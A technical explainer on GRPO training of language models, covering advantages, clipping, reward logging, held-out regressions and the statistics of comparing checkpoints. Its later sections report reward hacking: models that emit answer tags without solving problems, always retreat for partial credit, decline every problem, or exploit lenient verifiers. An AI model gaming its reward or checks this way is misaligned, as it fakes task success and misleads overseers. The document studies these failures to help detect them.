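# Policy drift and held-out regression in GRPO: why training reward can rise while generalisation falls

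## How does GRPO train a language model, and what does its reward measure?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for language models. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. It spread after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which GRPO raised a model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

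The training reward in GRPO is the average score of the answers the model writes during training. In some runs it keeps rising while accuracy on held-out problems, which the model never trains on, stalls or falls. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and judging them requires knowing what GRPO changes in the model and what the training reward averages.

### From scores to advantages

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. The model is called a policy when it is treated as a probability distribution over answers to a given problem, and training shifts the probabilities.

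In each GRPO step, the policy writes G complete answers, called rollouts, to each problem in a batch. A verifier, an ordinary program, extracts the final answer from each rollout and checks whether it is correct. For a mathematics problem, it might compare the boxed number at the end of the text with the known solution; for a programming problem, it can run the code on test cases. Researchers call this setting reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The first GRPO run, in *DeepSeekMath*, used a second neural network to score answers instead. DeepSeek switched to fixed rules for the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because its models had learned to exploit neural scorers in large runs.

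Each rollout's reward then becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy generates eight rollouts for a problem, and each earns a reward of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, so GRPO reinforces a false start in a correct rollout with the same weight as the step that solved the problem.

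The software now raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones, then generates new rollouts from the updated model. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose AIME figures appear above, took 10,400 such steps, each with 32 problems and 16 rollouts per problem.

GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needed a second large network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean instead, which saves a lot of memory. Implementations differ. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) compares each rollout's reward with the mean of the *other* rollouts' rewards and divides by the n − 1 version of the standard deviation, which would turn the example's advantages into +1.85 and −0.62.

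If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. This is common. A problem that the model solves one time in ten will produce eight wrong answers with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes these groups as an artifact of small samples. After some training, the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 35.3% of problems correctly in all of four attempts, but only 10.2% in all of 256. The model still got the remaining problems wrong some of the time, so larger groups could have produced a training signal from them.

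Advantages within a group always add up to zero (2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, apart from rounding). As a result, the loss, which is the number the optimiser works on, doesn't show whether the model is improving. This can surprise people who come from other kinds of machine learning. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) advises against monitoring the loss at all. That leaves the reward as the measure of progress during training.

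### The objective, term by term

The full quantity that GRPO maximises, which comes from *DeepSeekMath*, is easiest to read in pieces:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} S_i\Big],\qquad S_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t}\big(C_{i,t}-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big)$$

$$C_{i,t}=\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

$$w_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

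𝔼 is an average over problems and their groups of rollouts, and q is the problem. S_i is what the i-th rollout adds to the total, L_i is its length in tokens, and C_{i,t} is the contribution of its t-th token, o_{i,t}. π_old is the policy that generated the rollouts, and π_θ is the policy being trained.

The probability ratio w is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. A value of 1.1 means the token has become 10% more likely. The current policy differs from the one that generated the rollouts because generation is slow, so engineers produce a large batch and take several updates from it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 parts, with one update for each. By the last part, the policy that generated the rollouts was fifteen updates out of date.

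The clip limits how far the policy moves on each batch of rollouts. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, the objective stops improving once a token in a good rollout has become 20% more likely, so there is no gradient to raise it further. A token with probability 0.01 can therefore rise only to about 0.012 before fresh rollouts arrive, while one at 0.9 is effectively unrestricted, since 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. The "min" makes the restriction one-sided, so if an update has moved a token the wrong way, the full correction still applies. The limit is also soft. Fontana and colleagues show that the optimiser's momentum can carry the policy past the boundary even after the clip has removed the gradient. In runs that take a single update per batch, as the original one did, w stays at 1 and the clip has no effect.

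Dividing by L_i gives every rollout the same total weight regardless of length, but as a side effect it favours longer wrong answers over shorter ones.

The KL term, weighted by the coefficient β, is optional. It penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of training. *DeepSeekMath* uses a β of 0.04, and *DeepSeek-R1* uses 0.001. The default is zero in Hugging Face's widely used open-source implementation, documented in *GRPO Trainer*. Whether to drop the penalty is disputed.

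Later researchers have altered nearly every part of this formula. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) raised the upper clip limit, gave every token equal weight across the group, changed the treatment of overlong answers, and filtered out problems whose rollouts were all right or all wrong. Together these changes took a 32-billion-parameter model from 30% to 50% on AIME 2024. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which removes the division by answer length and by the standard deviation. They object that dividing by the standard deviation favours problems the model almost always or almost never solves. For instance, a correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is the only correct one in a group of eight, but +1.00 if four are correct.

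Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) in a paper of the same name. GSPO computes one probability ratio for the whole answer and clips whole answers. They argue that the reward is given to the whole answer, so the correction should apply to all of it, and that ratios for single tokens add noise that builds up over long texts. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of agents that learn in several stages, uses GSPO throughout.

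### Entropy, KL divergence, Pass@k and truncation

Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are. If the model splits the probability evenly between "so" and "but", the entropy at that position is 0.69; if training shifts the odds to 90:10, it falls to 0.33. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and for this shift it is 0.37. A model can move far from its starting point without its entropy falling. If the odds change from 90:10 to 10:90, for example, the entropy stays the same, but the KL divergence from the earlier distribution is 1.76. Hugging Face's trainer logs the average entropy over the generated tokens, but it logs the KL divergence only when β is above zero, and the default is zero.

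Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, its Pass@1 on that problem is 25% and its Pass@8 is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. Xiong and colleagues also found a wide gap on a set of mathematics problems, where a base model scored 26.5% at Pass@1 and 81.3% at Pass@256 before RL training.

Truncation occurs when a response is cut off at the token limit. If the limit is 1,024 tokens, a correct solution that needs 1,100 is cut off before its final line, so the verifier finds no answer to accept.

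### What the training reward averages

The training reward at a given step is the mean score of that step's rollouts. The group in the worked example averages 0.25, but this value depends on the scoring convention. Yu and colleagues score a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, so the same group would average −0.5 on their scale. The advantages are the same under both conventions because the formula removes the offset and the scale, but a reward curve on the Yu scale does not show the percentage of correct answers.

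Many rewards also measure more than correctness. *DeepSeek-R1* adds a format reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags, and weights it equally with accuracy. In *RAVEC* (2026), a study of models that work with images, correctness makes up 0.9 of the reward and valid format 0.1. A model can gain the format portion without solving any more problems. Even the correctness portion measures only whether the verifier marks an answer as correct. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Raj and colleagues found that GRPO raised their model's score by about 35 points. The share of answers with a boxed result rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. Most of the gain therefore coincided with more answers being boxed, though they did not regrade the unboxed answers, so it is unclear how many of those were already right. This was a benchmark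 score, but a training reward that relies on the same box can rise in the same way.

The reward also depends on the sampling settings. The temperature controls how random the draws are. At a temperature of 1, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the software draws tokens at exactly the probabilities the model assigns, so the reward reflects typical attempts, including unlucky ones. A lower temperature favours the likeliest tokens and can give a different score for the same model. The token limit can also affect the score. At step 8,200 of the R1-Zero run, DeepSeek doubled the limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both performance and answer length jumped. A reader who did not know about the change could mistake the jump for a sudden gain in ability.

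What the training reward measures also depends on whether the model has already trained on the problems. During the first pass through the training set, each problem is new to the model, so if the reward is plain correctness and no problems have been filtered out, the reward curve is a fair estimate of accuracy on fresh problems of the same kind, at the training settings. From the second pass on, it estimates accuracy on problems the model has already trained on. The number of steps before the second pass varies widely. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps amounted to 1.6 passes. Yu and colleagues had about 17,000 problems and used 512 per step, so a full pass took roughly 33 steps, or fewer when filtering used up extra problems. They report that the final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting. However, they give no figures for the correlation,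 and their validation problems came from AIME rather than the training source, so memorised problems are only one possible reason.

A test score, by contrast, comes from a fixed set of problems outside the training data, usually with its own sampling settings. The training reward can be compared fairly with a score on held-out examples if the same scorer produces both. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) made this comparison with a language model as judge, and both scores rose together in that run.

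### How filtering changes the curve

Groups with identical rewards take as much compute to generate as any others but provide no training signal, so many teams discard them and keep sampling until the batch is full, a practice known as dynamic sampling. The final batch is sometimes only a small fraction of what was sampled. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), on a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports generating up to three to nine times more samples per batch. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on turning questions into database queries, draws twelve candidate problems for every place in the batch.

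If the logged reward covers only the groups that survive, it can fall while the model improves. Take four problems with eight rollouts each (the numbers are invented):

| Problem | Correct, earlier step | Correct, later step |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| B | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| C | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| D | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Average, all problems | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Average, after filtering | 0.50 (B and C) | 0.31 (C and D) |

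The model got better at three problems and worse at none, yet the filtered average dropped by more than a third. The filter removed problem B because the model had mastered it and added problem D because the model had just begun to solve it. Stricter filters distort the average more. *ReNCE* (2026) keeps only problems on which at least half the rollouts are wrong, so the average over the kept problems can never exceed 0.5, however capable the model becomes.

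Sampling some problems more than others has a similar effect. If a problem with a 90% success rate gets 8 rollouts and one with a 10% success rate gets 24, the average success rate is 30% over rollouts but 50% over problems.

Truncated answers cause the same problem. If 50 of 100 rollouts are correct and 20 of the others hit the token limit, the average reward is 50% when the truncated ones count as wrong and 62.5% when the software leaves them out. Yu and colleagues tried excluding truncated answers from the update, and later added a penalty that grows as an answer nears the limit. With their settings, a correct answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5 instead of 1, so the average reward can fall as answers get longer even if the number of correct answers stays the same.

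None of this does harm if the team also logs the average reward over all rollouts before any filtering, and the share of groups whose rewards were identical. Hugging Face's trainer records that share. If this information isn't logged during the run, it may be impossible to recover afterwards. Raj and colleagues trained on a mixture of mathematics, tool use and other tasks, and discarded groups with identical rewards. Their logs did not identify the discarded groups, so they could not later work out what mixture the model had trained on.

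## What counts as a held-out regression, and where has one been seen?

In March 2025, *DAPO* gave an early warning when it reported that final training reward often correlated only weakly with validation accuracy. Reward rose steadily in most of the experiments, but the correlation compares only the final scores of different runs, so it doesn't establish that any model got worse at unseen problems. Two runs might finish with rewards of 0.7 and 0.8 and the same accuracy on AIME, and that accuracy might have risen during both. The team had probably seen some runs go wrong, since they monitored answer length and validation accuracy together to judge whether an experiment was deteriorating.

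Three different outcomes can lie behind a complaint that reward and accuracy have come apart:

| Outcome | Training reward | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Rises | Stops rising |
| Regression | Holds or rises | Falls from an earlier checkpoint by more than sampling error |
| Collapse | Falls | Usually falls too |

In a held-out regression, the model does worse on held-out problems than an earlier checkpoint did, and the reward curve does not show it. The earlier checkpoint need not be the starting model. A model whose held-out accuracy goes from 10% to 40% and then back to 30% has regressed, even though it is three times as accurate as when training began. A plateau wastes compute but does not make the model worse. A collapse is visible on the reward curve, so a team can catch it without a held-out test.

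### A run that passed through all three

In *RLoop*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of a regression. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's 17,000 problems with the DAPO version of GRPO, using groups of 16 rollouts of at most 2,048 tokens each. They tested checkpoints on the 30 AIME 2024 problems, with 32 answers to each.

The training reward rose for more than 700 steps, but AIME accuracy and Pass@32 stalled or fell from about step 140. Later in the paper, Zeng and colleagues put the peak of AIME accuracy near step 300, followed by a steady decline. Perhaps the gains slowed at about step 140 and accuracy peaked near step 300, in which case the run had a plateau, then a regression, and then a collapse around step 750. They plot the regression but don't state its size. The gradient norm, which measures the size of the gradient used to update the model, started to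 grow explosively after step 600 and soon passed 50.

The 750 steps amounted to about 45 passes through the training problems. Step 140 fell in the ninth pass and step 300 at the end of the eighteenth, so the model had already trained on every problem many times when AIME accuracy began to decline. Zeng and colleagues call this pattern "RL overfitting". As with DAPO, an AIME accuracy curve can't confirm that the model overfitted, because the AIME problems come from a different source than the training problems.

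They also measured which problems the model gained and lost between each pair of checkpoints. The learning rate (unrelated to the optimiser setting of that name) is the share of validation problems that the later checkpoint solves and the earlier one doesn't. The forgetting rate is the share that the earlier checkpoint solves and the later one doesn't. The change in score is the learning rate minus the forgetting rate. For example, if the earlier checkpoint solves 15 of 30 problems, and the later one gains four but loses seven, the learning rate is 13%, the forgetting rate is 23%, and the score drops from 50% to 40%.

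The paper arranges these rates into learning and forgetting matrices, with one cell for each pair of checkpoints. The model kept solving new problems throughout training, but forgetting often exceeded 10% and reached 35% between distant checkpoints, which is ten or eleven problems on AIME. Learning outpaced forgetting early on, but forgetting later caught up or overtook it. Accuracy can therefore stay flat while the set of problems the model solves changes a lot.

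Some of this turnover could be chance. If a problem counts as solved when any of 32 answers is correct, a model with a 2% success rate on it will solve it in about 48% of tests. Two tests of the *same* checkpoint would then show the problem as solved and then "forgotten" about a quarter of the time. But chance should produce roughly as much forgetting between neighbouring checkpoints as between distant ones, and Zeng and colleagues found the highest rates between distant ones, so the model's behaviour was also changing. The wording of its solutions changed too. The overlap in pairs of adjacent words was typically above 0.26 for solutions from the same checkpoint and below 0.2 for solutions from different checkpoints, and it shrank as the checkpoints got further apart.

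The table shows how much harm the ordinary run did. It gives percentage scores for the starting model and for the checkpoint with the highest AIME accuracy from 600 steps of training. Single-try accuracy is an average over 32 answers.

| Benchmark | Single try, start | Single try, trained | Pass@32, start | Pass@32, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.0 | 31.0 | 46.7 | 63.3 |
| MinervaMath | 8.5 | 18.4 | 31.6 | 29.6 |
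| Omni-Math | 8.0 | 19.8 | 36.2 | 30.0 |
| MATH-500 | 24.7 | 56.8 | 76.0 | 70.2 |

Single-try accuracy was far above the starting point on all four benchmarks, so the later decline on AIME reversed only part of a large gain. Pass@32 fell on every benchmark except AIME. Zeng and colleagues suspect that AIME was the exception because it resembles the training problems. It may also be because they picked the checkpoint that did best on AIME.

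### How large must a fall be?

A test score is an estimate from a limited number of problems. If a model answers each of n problems once and its true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a single score is 9.1 percentage points on 30 problems and 2.2 points on 500. The difference between two checkpoints' scores is less certain because both scores have error. If each checkpoint answered its own random set of problems, the standard error of the difference would be 12.9 points with 30 problems each and 3.2 points with 500. By the usual rule of thumb of two standard errors, a fall would have to exceed about 26 points with 30 problems, or 6 points with 500, to be distinguishable from chance.

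Sampling many answers per problem reduces part of this uncertainty. *DAPO* averages 32 answers to each AIME problem, 960 in all. Even if a model had a 50% chance on every problem, where sampling error is largest, the standard error from sampling would be only 1.6 points. But AIME has only 30 problems, so a five-point fall in this average could well be real for those 30 and still be weak evidence of how the model would do on next year's 30.

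It is better to compare the checkpoints on the same problems, one problem at a time. Problems that both solve or both fail then drop out of the calculation. If the later checkpoint fails L problems that the earlier one solved, and solves G that the earlier one failed, the net loss is L − G. If only chance is at work, the standard error of this difference is about √(L + G). McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, is based on this idea. If a model loses 25 problems out of 500 and gains 10, its score falls by 15 problems, or three percentage points. That fall is 2.5 standard errors, which is good evidence of a regression. If the model loses 95 and gains 80, the same fall is only 1.1 standard errors.

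L and G, the numbers of problems lost and gained, are the counts behind the forgetting and learning matrices. On AIME, a model that lost ten problems and gained five would drop by 17 percentage points, which is only 1.3 standard errors. A decline across many successive checkpoints is stronger evidence than a single comparison, although the checkpoints are all tested on the same 30 problems.

Researchers usually measure a fall from the best checkpoint, which also tends to exaggerate the fall, because the best checkpoint's score is partly luck. If ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each score has an independent error of 2.2 points, the highest score will average about 53.4%. A typical later checkpoint will then seem to have lost more than three points although nothing has changed. On 30 problems, the same calculation gives an apparent loss of 14 points. Checkpoints tested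 on the same problems share some of their error, so the real effect is smaller than this, but it doesn't disappear.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, describes two tests of the same checkpoint of a search agent, a model that looks up information before answering. With only about 36 questions per benchmark, the checkpoint scored 66.7% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, another question-answering benchmark. With 500 questions per benchmark, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. If the second pair of scores had come from a later checkpoint, the drop would have looked like a serious regression.

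The remedy is to pick the best checkpoint on one set of problems and measure the fall on another. Both checkpoints must also be tested the same way. Verma reports two evaluations of another checkpoint, each with 500 questions per benchmark, which averaged 30.8% and about 23.1%. A gap that large is hard to attribute to sampling error, and the book leaves it unresolved.

All of this concerns a single run, which is not enough to show whether a training method tends to cause regressions, because runs with identical settings but different random seeds can produce different results. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, measured this variation with nine GRPO runs, three seeds for each of three reward rules. They scored every checkpoint on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks, enough to keep sampling error to a few tenths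 of a point. Yet over the first 180 steps, the best scores from runs that differed only in their seed were 3.0 to 5.2 points apart.

Verma works out what variation of this size means for claims about methods. The number of runs needed for each of two methods is

$$n\approx\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. The two z values are 1.96 and 0.84 for a conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a σ of five points, it takes about 16 runs of each method to detect a five-point difference and about 99 to detect a two-point one. Hardly anyone trains that many models. A single run can show that a regression is possible, but it says little about how common regressions are.

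### Other declines in 2026

Verma describes a run that fits the definition of a regression. A search agent's training reward held at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy, which Verma measured separately, fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The project used tests of 500 and 36 questions. If the two accuracy scores are treated as independent, the fall would be about 2.6 standard errors on 500 questions but less than one on 36. The reward combined a score for correct answers with scores for search behaviour, such as making fewer searches. The reward stayed level because the model scored higher on search behaviour while giving fewer correct answers.

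Jayadas and colleagues saw a milder case when they trained Qwen3.5-0.8B to search Wikipedia and answer questions that require several linked facts. In one run that rewarded only exact matches, the held-out score peaked early and then fell, while the exact-match training reward rose quickly and then stayed roughly flat. The best held-out score in the first 180 steps was 26.4%, and no checkpoint up to step 230 beat it. They don't state how far the score fell, so the drop may be too small to count as a held-out regression.

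The slip happened before the model had seen any question twice, since a full pass through the training questions took about 312 steps. Repeated practice on the same questions therefore didn't cause it. Another seed with the same reward rule improved instead. Its best score rose from 24.9% in the first 180 steps to 31.8% by the end of the pass, so anyone who had stopped that run at step 180 would have badly underestimated it.

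All nine runs finished far above the untrained model's 9.2%. The best reached 35.2% and was still improving when training stopped. Each run's reported score is the highest from its 18 to 31 checkpoints, selected on the same questions used to report the result, and Jayadas and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the scores.

In *Autorubric*, a paper on grading text with checklists, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report a sharper decline. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow complex instructions, using 321 prompts for training and 81 for validation. A second language model checked each response against about seven criteria, and the score was the share of criteria met, weighted by importance. The validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45.

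By the classification above, this was a collapse rather than a held-out regression, because the training score fell too. Its average was 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts, 0.825 in the third, and 0.698 in the fifth and last. The run also may not have used GRPO. Rao and Callison-Burch give a group size of eight, which suggests a group-based method, but they don't name the algorithm in their account of the training.

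Step 25 was the best of ten checkpoints, so its score of 0.795 may be partly luck, and the rise to that score is uncertain. On new responses graded by a different model, 25 prompts improved, 18 got worse and 38 stayed the same, a net gain of about one standard error by the paired method above. Selection is less of a concern for the fall, because the fall was much larger than the rise and left the score 0.127 below that of the starting model, which had not been chosen for its score.

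### A long run that kept its gains

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) provide the main counterexample in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They set aside 1,000 randomly chosen problems from Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, and trained on the rest. Every 100 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each held-out problem. Because the held-out problems come from the same source as the training problems, a widening gap between training and held-out scores would point to memorisation rather than a change in the type of problem. With 1,000 problems, the standard error of the held-out score is at most 1.6 percentage points.

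They described the held-out score R as a function of the computing time C, measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour):

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the score at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing time at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If the ceiling is above the starting score, the curve never falls, so a run with a substantial regression would drop below it.

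The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the later scores closely followed its predictions. Scores for a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, also followed their predicted curve through 7,100 steps.

This is strong evidence that a regression isn't inevitable, but the prediction wasn't very demanding. With the fitted values for the 8-billion-parameter run (C_mid of 10,909 hours and B of 1.70), the curve had covered 93% of its rise at 50,000 hours and would cover 98% at 100,000. So the second half of the run mainly tested whether the model would keep its gains, and it did. Three repeats of a shorter run gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, and Khatri and colleagues use 0.02 as their margin of error.

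Their recipe, ScaleRL, is related to GRPO but uses a different loss, CISPO. CISPO limits how much weight the probability ratio can give a token, whereas GRPO's clip can remove the token's gradient entirely. The loss alone is unlikely to explain the stability, because a version of ScaleRL with DAPO's loss reached a similar ceiling in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. A pass through the data took roughly 1,500 GPU-hours in most runs, so the 16,000 GPU-hour runs made around ten passes, slightly beyond the point where AIME accuracy stalled in *RLoop*. ScaleRL also stops training on any problem once the model has solved it at least 90% of the time, so the later passes covered fewer problems.

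The two studies differ in too many ways to say which factor mattered. Khatri and colleagues had three times as many problems, first fine-tuned their model on worked solutions, and allowed 14,000 tokens or more per answer, while Zeng and colleagues allowed 2,048. Less careful recipes did fail in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. Their starting recipe, which was close to GRPO, became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and an extended GRPO run lost accuracy as more of its answers hit the token limit. They compared the recipes on held-out scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether the GRPO run regressed or collapsed.

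Whether a run appears to have stopped improving can also depend on which held-out problems are used. In runs with smaller batches, Khatri and colleagues saw scores on outside benchmarks level off early while scores on the held-out Polaris problems, which came from the same source as the training data, were still rising. The 8-billion-parameter ScaleRL model, by contrast, kept improving on both AIME 2024 and the Polaris problems.

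## Do the training reward and the held-out test measure the same thing?

Differences in scoring, as well as the choice of held-out problems, can create a gap between training and test. The same model can earn a high reward on one set of problems and a low score on an equally hard set if the two scoring programs look for the answer in different parts of the output. Two explanations are therefore worth checking before memorised problems or lost ability: the reward may count something other than solving the problem, or the test may mark answers by different rules.

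### Rewards for something other than the right answer

The training reward and the held-out test most clearly measure different things when the reward ignores the answer. In one small experiment, GRPO trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic word problems. The prompt asked the model to work step by step and put its final number between answer tags, but the reward checked only for the tags. Over 100 steps, the share of answers with tags rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy on 50 held-out problems fell from 0.228 to 0.025. This held-out regression is more than three standard errors even with each problem counted as a single answer, but it comes from one seed and a very small model, with half a billion parameters.

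Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 steps, when tag use reached 0.968 and accuracy fell to 0.060. A rollout that skipped the arithmetic got the same reward as one that got it right, so the reward did not favour correct arithmetic. Once nearly every rollout had tags, the rewards within a group were identical and the advantages were close to zero, so further training couldn't restore accuracy. The scores don't show whether the model had lost the ability to do the sums or had just stopped doing them. Another run with the same model weighted correctness at 0.7 and tags at 0.3. In that run, tag use rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325.

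A format-only reward doesn't always do this much harm. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with the same kind of reward, and test accuracy rose from 0.183 to 0.260 with one seed and 0.225 with the other. A reward for correct answers raised it to 0.444. One possible reason accuracy didn't fall with the format-only reward is that the reward had little left to change, since Hou's prompt included three worked examples and 94% of the model's answers already had the right format before training.

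Hou also describes how a team can miss the problem even when it tests on held-out data, if it scores that data with the same faulty reward. The validation code at first reused the training reward, so the format-only runs showed an "accuracy" near 1.0 for all 80 steps.

Even when the reward includes correctness, the model can drop something else the designers wanted. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, used DAPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark. A right prediction earned 3 points, a wrong one lost 3, and correct formatting added up to 1. Nothing checked the reasoning. Near step 24,000 the answers became very long and the reward dropped sharply. The answers then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the required format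 and the prediction, and the reward recovered.

The model had stopped reasoning, but this was not a held-out regression. Mule and colleagues report 72.7% test accuracy for the model trained this way. Guessing would score 25%, because the model must pick the better idea in both orders. When they then added a penalty for answers under 600 characters and strengthened the KL penalty, the model began repeating three or four sentences before its prediction. Fine-tuning the model on written explanations before the reinforcement learning did keep the reasoning coherent.

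Partial credit for playing safe can be more damaging. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a network to navigate mazes. Reaching the goal earned 1, retreating to an easily reached safe square earned 0.4, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned nothing. Within a few updates of GRPO, the network always retreated. A network that reaches the goal in 20% of attempts and fails in the rest averages 0.2, so it can double its reward by always retreating. Once every rollout retreats, they all earn the same reward, so the advantages are zero and the policy stops learning. This network had only 4 million parameters and no language ability, but a close relative of GRPO also produced a language model that declined every mathematics problem.

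Verma's search agent, which earned part of its reward for searching less, belongs with these cases too.

### Wrong answers that the verifier accepts

A reward for correctness can be no more accurate than the verifier that assigns it. Suppose a customer buys three books at 6 dollars each and pays with a 50-dollar note. The right change is 32 dollars. A model writes that 3 × 6 = 18 and 50 − 18 = 32, then subtracts 18 again by mistake and concludes that the change is 14 dollars. A verifier that accepts the right number anywhere in the text will find the 32 and mark the answer correct, which is a false positive. A false negative is a right answer that the verifier rejects.

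In GRPO, a false positive also reduces the advantage given to correct answers. In the earlier group of eight rollouts with two right answers, each right answer had an advantage of +1.73. If the verifier also accepts two of the wrong answers, the mean reward doubles to 0.5 and all four accepted answers get +1.00. Training then reinforces the double subtraction as strongly as the correct solution. A model could even learn to scatter plausible numbers through its working, which would raise the reward without solving the problem.

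*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing verifiers before training, defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of right answers that it rejects. The experiment with the 0.5B model lets readers compare three rules on the same 500 answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a more capable model, identified the final number in each answer, which was right in 140 of them (28%).

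| Where the rule looks | Accuracy it reports | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the text | 38.4% | 15.8% | 3.6% |
| Last number in the text | 26.6% | 1.4% | 8.6% |
| Between the answer tags | 9.2% | 0.6% | 68.6% |

A team that used the first rule for the reward and the third for the test would see a 29-point gap between the two scores before any training. Taking the last number as the answer is the most accurate of the three rules, but it fails on a conclusion such as "Mike pays 3 dollars every 7 days".

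The tag rule has few false positives, but it can still exaggerate progress. When it was the reward, the held-out score under that rule rose from 0.100 to 0.270, while the share of answers with tags rose from 0.417 to 0.890. At the start, about 24% of the tagged answers were right. If that accuracy had stayed the same, the extra tags alone would have raised the score to 0.213, accounting for two thirds of the gain.

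According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier noise, a verifier's error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger its errors. Random errors mostly slow learning, because no particular behaviour triggers them. Errors that the model can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, because GRPO reinforces the behaviour that triggers them. An audit of the verifier before training can also be out of date by the end. The review cites a reference-free verifier that correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

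Programming rewards have the same weakness when the tests cover too little, because a wrong program can pass all of them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies such test suites. It also describes arithmetic experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which systematic false positives caused anything from plateaus to collapse. The outcome depended on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate.

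*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a run in which the training reward and held-out accuracy diverged. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to judge mathematics answers and used it as the verifier. At each checkpoint, the policy answered 1,000 training problems, and GPT-4o, a stronger model, marked the answers independently. The training reward and GPT-4o's score stayed close for about 450 iterations. The reward then rose above GPT-4o's score, which eventually dropped steeply, and accuracy on the evaluation benchmarks fell before training collapsed. The verifier had performed well on a fixed set of answers, so its weakness appeared only once a policy was optimising against it. Training with a rule-based verifier in the same experiments showed no such instability.

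### When the test stops finding the answer

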